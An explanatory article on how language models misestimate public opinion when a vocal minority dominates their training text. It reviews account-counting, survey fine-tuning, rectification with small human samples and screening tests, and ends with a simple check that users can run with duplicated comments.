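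When nobody has polled a question, a chatbot may have only posts and articles to go on. If someone asks whether the neighbors support a new bus lane, the answer could reflect the views of a handful of residents who write about it every day. The error could then grow, because people who think they are in the minority post less, as Zhao and colleagues found. If a chatbot wrongly tells supporters of the bus lane that most people oppose it, some may stop writing about it, and later models will learn from text with even less support in it. There seems to be no study of whether this happens.

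### Counting accounts instead of posts

The most direct way to correct for a vocal minority is to count each writer once. Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, did this with Twitter accounts that had posted about Donald Trump or Joe Biden before the 2020 election. They had GPT-3.5 classify each user's age, income, education, likely vote and other traits from the user's profile and ten recent tweets. Each account counted as one respondent, however often it had posted. They then estimated how each type of person in each state would vote and weighted the types by their numbers in the population, a method known as multilevel regression and poststratification.

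Counting accounts doesn't correct for who has one or chooses to write about politics, and weighting by age or education helps only if people of the same type hold similar views whether or not they post. Cerina and Duch therefore added a correction for each candidate,

ln[(n₁/N₁) / (n₀/N₀)],

where n₁ is the number of the candidate's supporters in the sample and N₁ the number in the population, while n₀ and N₀ are the same figures for everyone else.

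In the original example, opponents of the policy were twice as likely to write as supporters, so 80 of the 400 opponents and 60 of the 600 supporters did. The correction subtracts ln[(80/400)/(60/600)], or ln 2, from the log-odds of opposition in the sample. This halves the odds from 80 to 60 to 40 to 60, which gives the true share of opponents, 40%. But to calculate the correction, someone must already know that 400 of the 1,000 people are opponents.

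Cerina and Duch took the national level of support from polling averages, so their method can help estimate how opinion varies between states, but it can't discover national support for something that nobody has polled. Its state estimates of the margin between the two main candidates were typically off by 6 points, compared with 5 for the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. Even after the correction, the estimates leaned about 5 points toward the Democrats.

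The error rose to 10 points in a larger sample of 30,154 accounts with as few as five tweets each, compared with the better result from 4,459 accounts with at least ten. The shorter excerpts may have made users harder to classify. The classifications were doubtful anyway, and weighting by income can do little good if the incomes are wrong. GPT-3.5 would put 590 more of every 1,000 users in the group earning over $100,000 than two human raters in close agreement would.

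This method addresses repetition by one account, so it is more relevant to the problem of a vocal minority than most alternatives. It doesn't work against a person with 50 accounts. It also requires posts with usernames attached, so it can't fix a model trained on text without them.

### Training on surveys

Other researchers leave the corpus as it is and teach the model to give answers closer to those in surveys. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four base models on 3,229 questions from Pew surveys. For each question, the model read a description of a group, such as people living in the South, and learned to match its probabilities for the answer letters to the percentages in that group. The training penalty was

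Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k),

where p_k is the share of the group that chose option k and q_k is the model's probability for it. The penalty is large when many people chose an answer that the model considers unlikely, so it discourages the model from putting everything on one option.

The researchers then tested the models on Pew surveys they had not used in training. For Llama-3-70B, the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094. An even split scored 0.178, and a fresh sample of the same respondents scored 0.031. The models also improved on the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs, and on groups absent from the training data. Suh and colleagues report an overall reduction of 32% to 46% on the Pew questions, though their published averages imply 32% to 40%. They estimate that 25 times as much survey data would bring one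 of the smaller models to 0.07, which is still more than twice the distance between human samples.

Training a model on survey questions corrects its final figures but has no particular effect on repetition. If a model regularly overestimates support for the side that posts more, this training could teach it to lower its estimate. But the more active side changes from issue to issue, so a correction learned on one subject could make the answer on another worse. Researchers would need to test for this by giving the trained models questions for which they had measured each opinion's share of both the corpus and the population.

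Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, took an earlier, different approach that gives opinions from the web less influence. They used a language model mainly to represent the meaning of questions from the General Social Survey. They then trained a separate network on the answers of 68,846 respondents, collected between 1972 and 2021, to predict how people with various patterns of belief would answer a given question in a given year.

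Accuracy here is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen "agree" answer above a randomly chosen "disagree" answer, so 0.5 is guessing. The language-model method scored 0.862 for years in which the survey had left out a question, compared with 0.807 for a method without a language model. For questions the survey had never asked, it scored 0.701. The method is therefore good at filling gaps between surveys but much less useful for a new dispute, where repeated opinions would be a greater worry.

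### Correcting a model with a small survey

A newer method, rectification, uses a small human sample to measure the model's error and then subtracts it. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, study how it works together with prompting and fine-tuning. In its simplest form,

corrected figure = model's average for everyone + average of (human answer − model's answer) among the people surveyed.

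Suppose a model simulates 10,000 residents, and 60% of them oppose a plan. Researchers also ask 400 randomly chosen residents. The model predicted that 61% of these 400 would be opposed, but only 41% are. Subtracting this 20-point error from the original 60% gives a corrected estimate of 40%.

The correction works even if researchers don't know whether the error came from repeated text, post-training or the wording of the question. But if the model can't predict which of the 400 people are opponents, the result will be no more precise than the small survey alone. Rothschild and colleagues point out that online surveys are still fairly cheap, so it may be simpler to ask more people. They also warn that respondents may have an AI tool fill in their answers, which would put the model's errors back into the sample meant to correct them.

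### Screening a model first

Researchers can also check a model for problems before paying for human answers. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) proposes three tests and applies them to models' estimates of how harmful men and women would consider various claims. One test is that a model's average opinion should fall between the opinions it gives for men and for women. Only 20% of 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic passed. Another is that answers should stay reasonably stable when a developer updates a model, but successive versions of GPT-3.5 gave significantly different ratings.

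The third test compares the answers with what is already known. GPT-3.5 gave different answers for men and women on harmless statements such as "A circle is round", while GPT-4 and two other models showed no significant difference on claims about abortion, where Neumann and colleagues had good reason to expect one. No model passed all three tests. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the tests are more useful today than the results.

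The tests can reject a bad model but can't detect a consistent effect of repetition. Suppose that 35% of men and 45% of women oppose a policy, for an average of 40%. A model that has learned from a vocal minority might give 75% for men, 85% for women and 80% overall. Every figure is 40 points too high, but the average still lies between the two groups, the difference between men and women is right, and the answers may be stable from one version to the next.

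None of these methods has the same effect as training a model to discount repeated text, which Schuster and colleagues have tried only on copies in a prompt. The practical remedy for now, when a model has learned errors from its training data, is to compare its figures with real people's answers.

### A check for anyone using a model

A user can do some of this in an hour, without access to the model's corpus. The user should first compare the model's estimates with several recent polls, preferably from after its training ended. Live search should be off, because otherwise the chatbot may find the results. The user should ask what percentage of people hold each view, not what the model thinks, and repeat the question in several new conversations. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so differences of that size may be sampling error.

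Next, the user should choose a recently polled question on which a minority is known to be loud. If 40% of people oppose a plan, a model's estimate of 48% may only reflect hedging toward 50%, but an estimate of 65% suggests another cause, perhaps the volume of opposing text. A single question proves little, so the test is worth repeating with a few others, including some where the loud minority is in favor.

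The last step tests how the model handles copies in the prompt, which matters most to someone using it to summarize comments or reviews. The user writes 20 short comments from 20 named people, 12 for a plan and eight against, and asks what percentage of the commenters oppose it. Then the user adds 20 copies of one opposing comment, first under the original writer's name and then under 20 new names.

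| Comments added | Correct answer | If the model counts texts | If it merges all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 20 copies, same name | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| 20 copies, 20 new names | 70% | 70% | 40% |

The version with new names tests whether a model ignores form letters. With real comments, the user would also have to check whether the 20 names belong to 20 different people, because the model can't determine that from the text.
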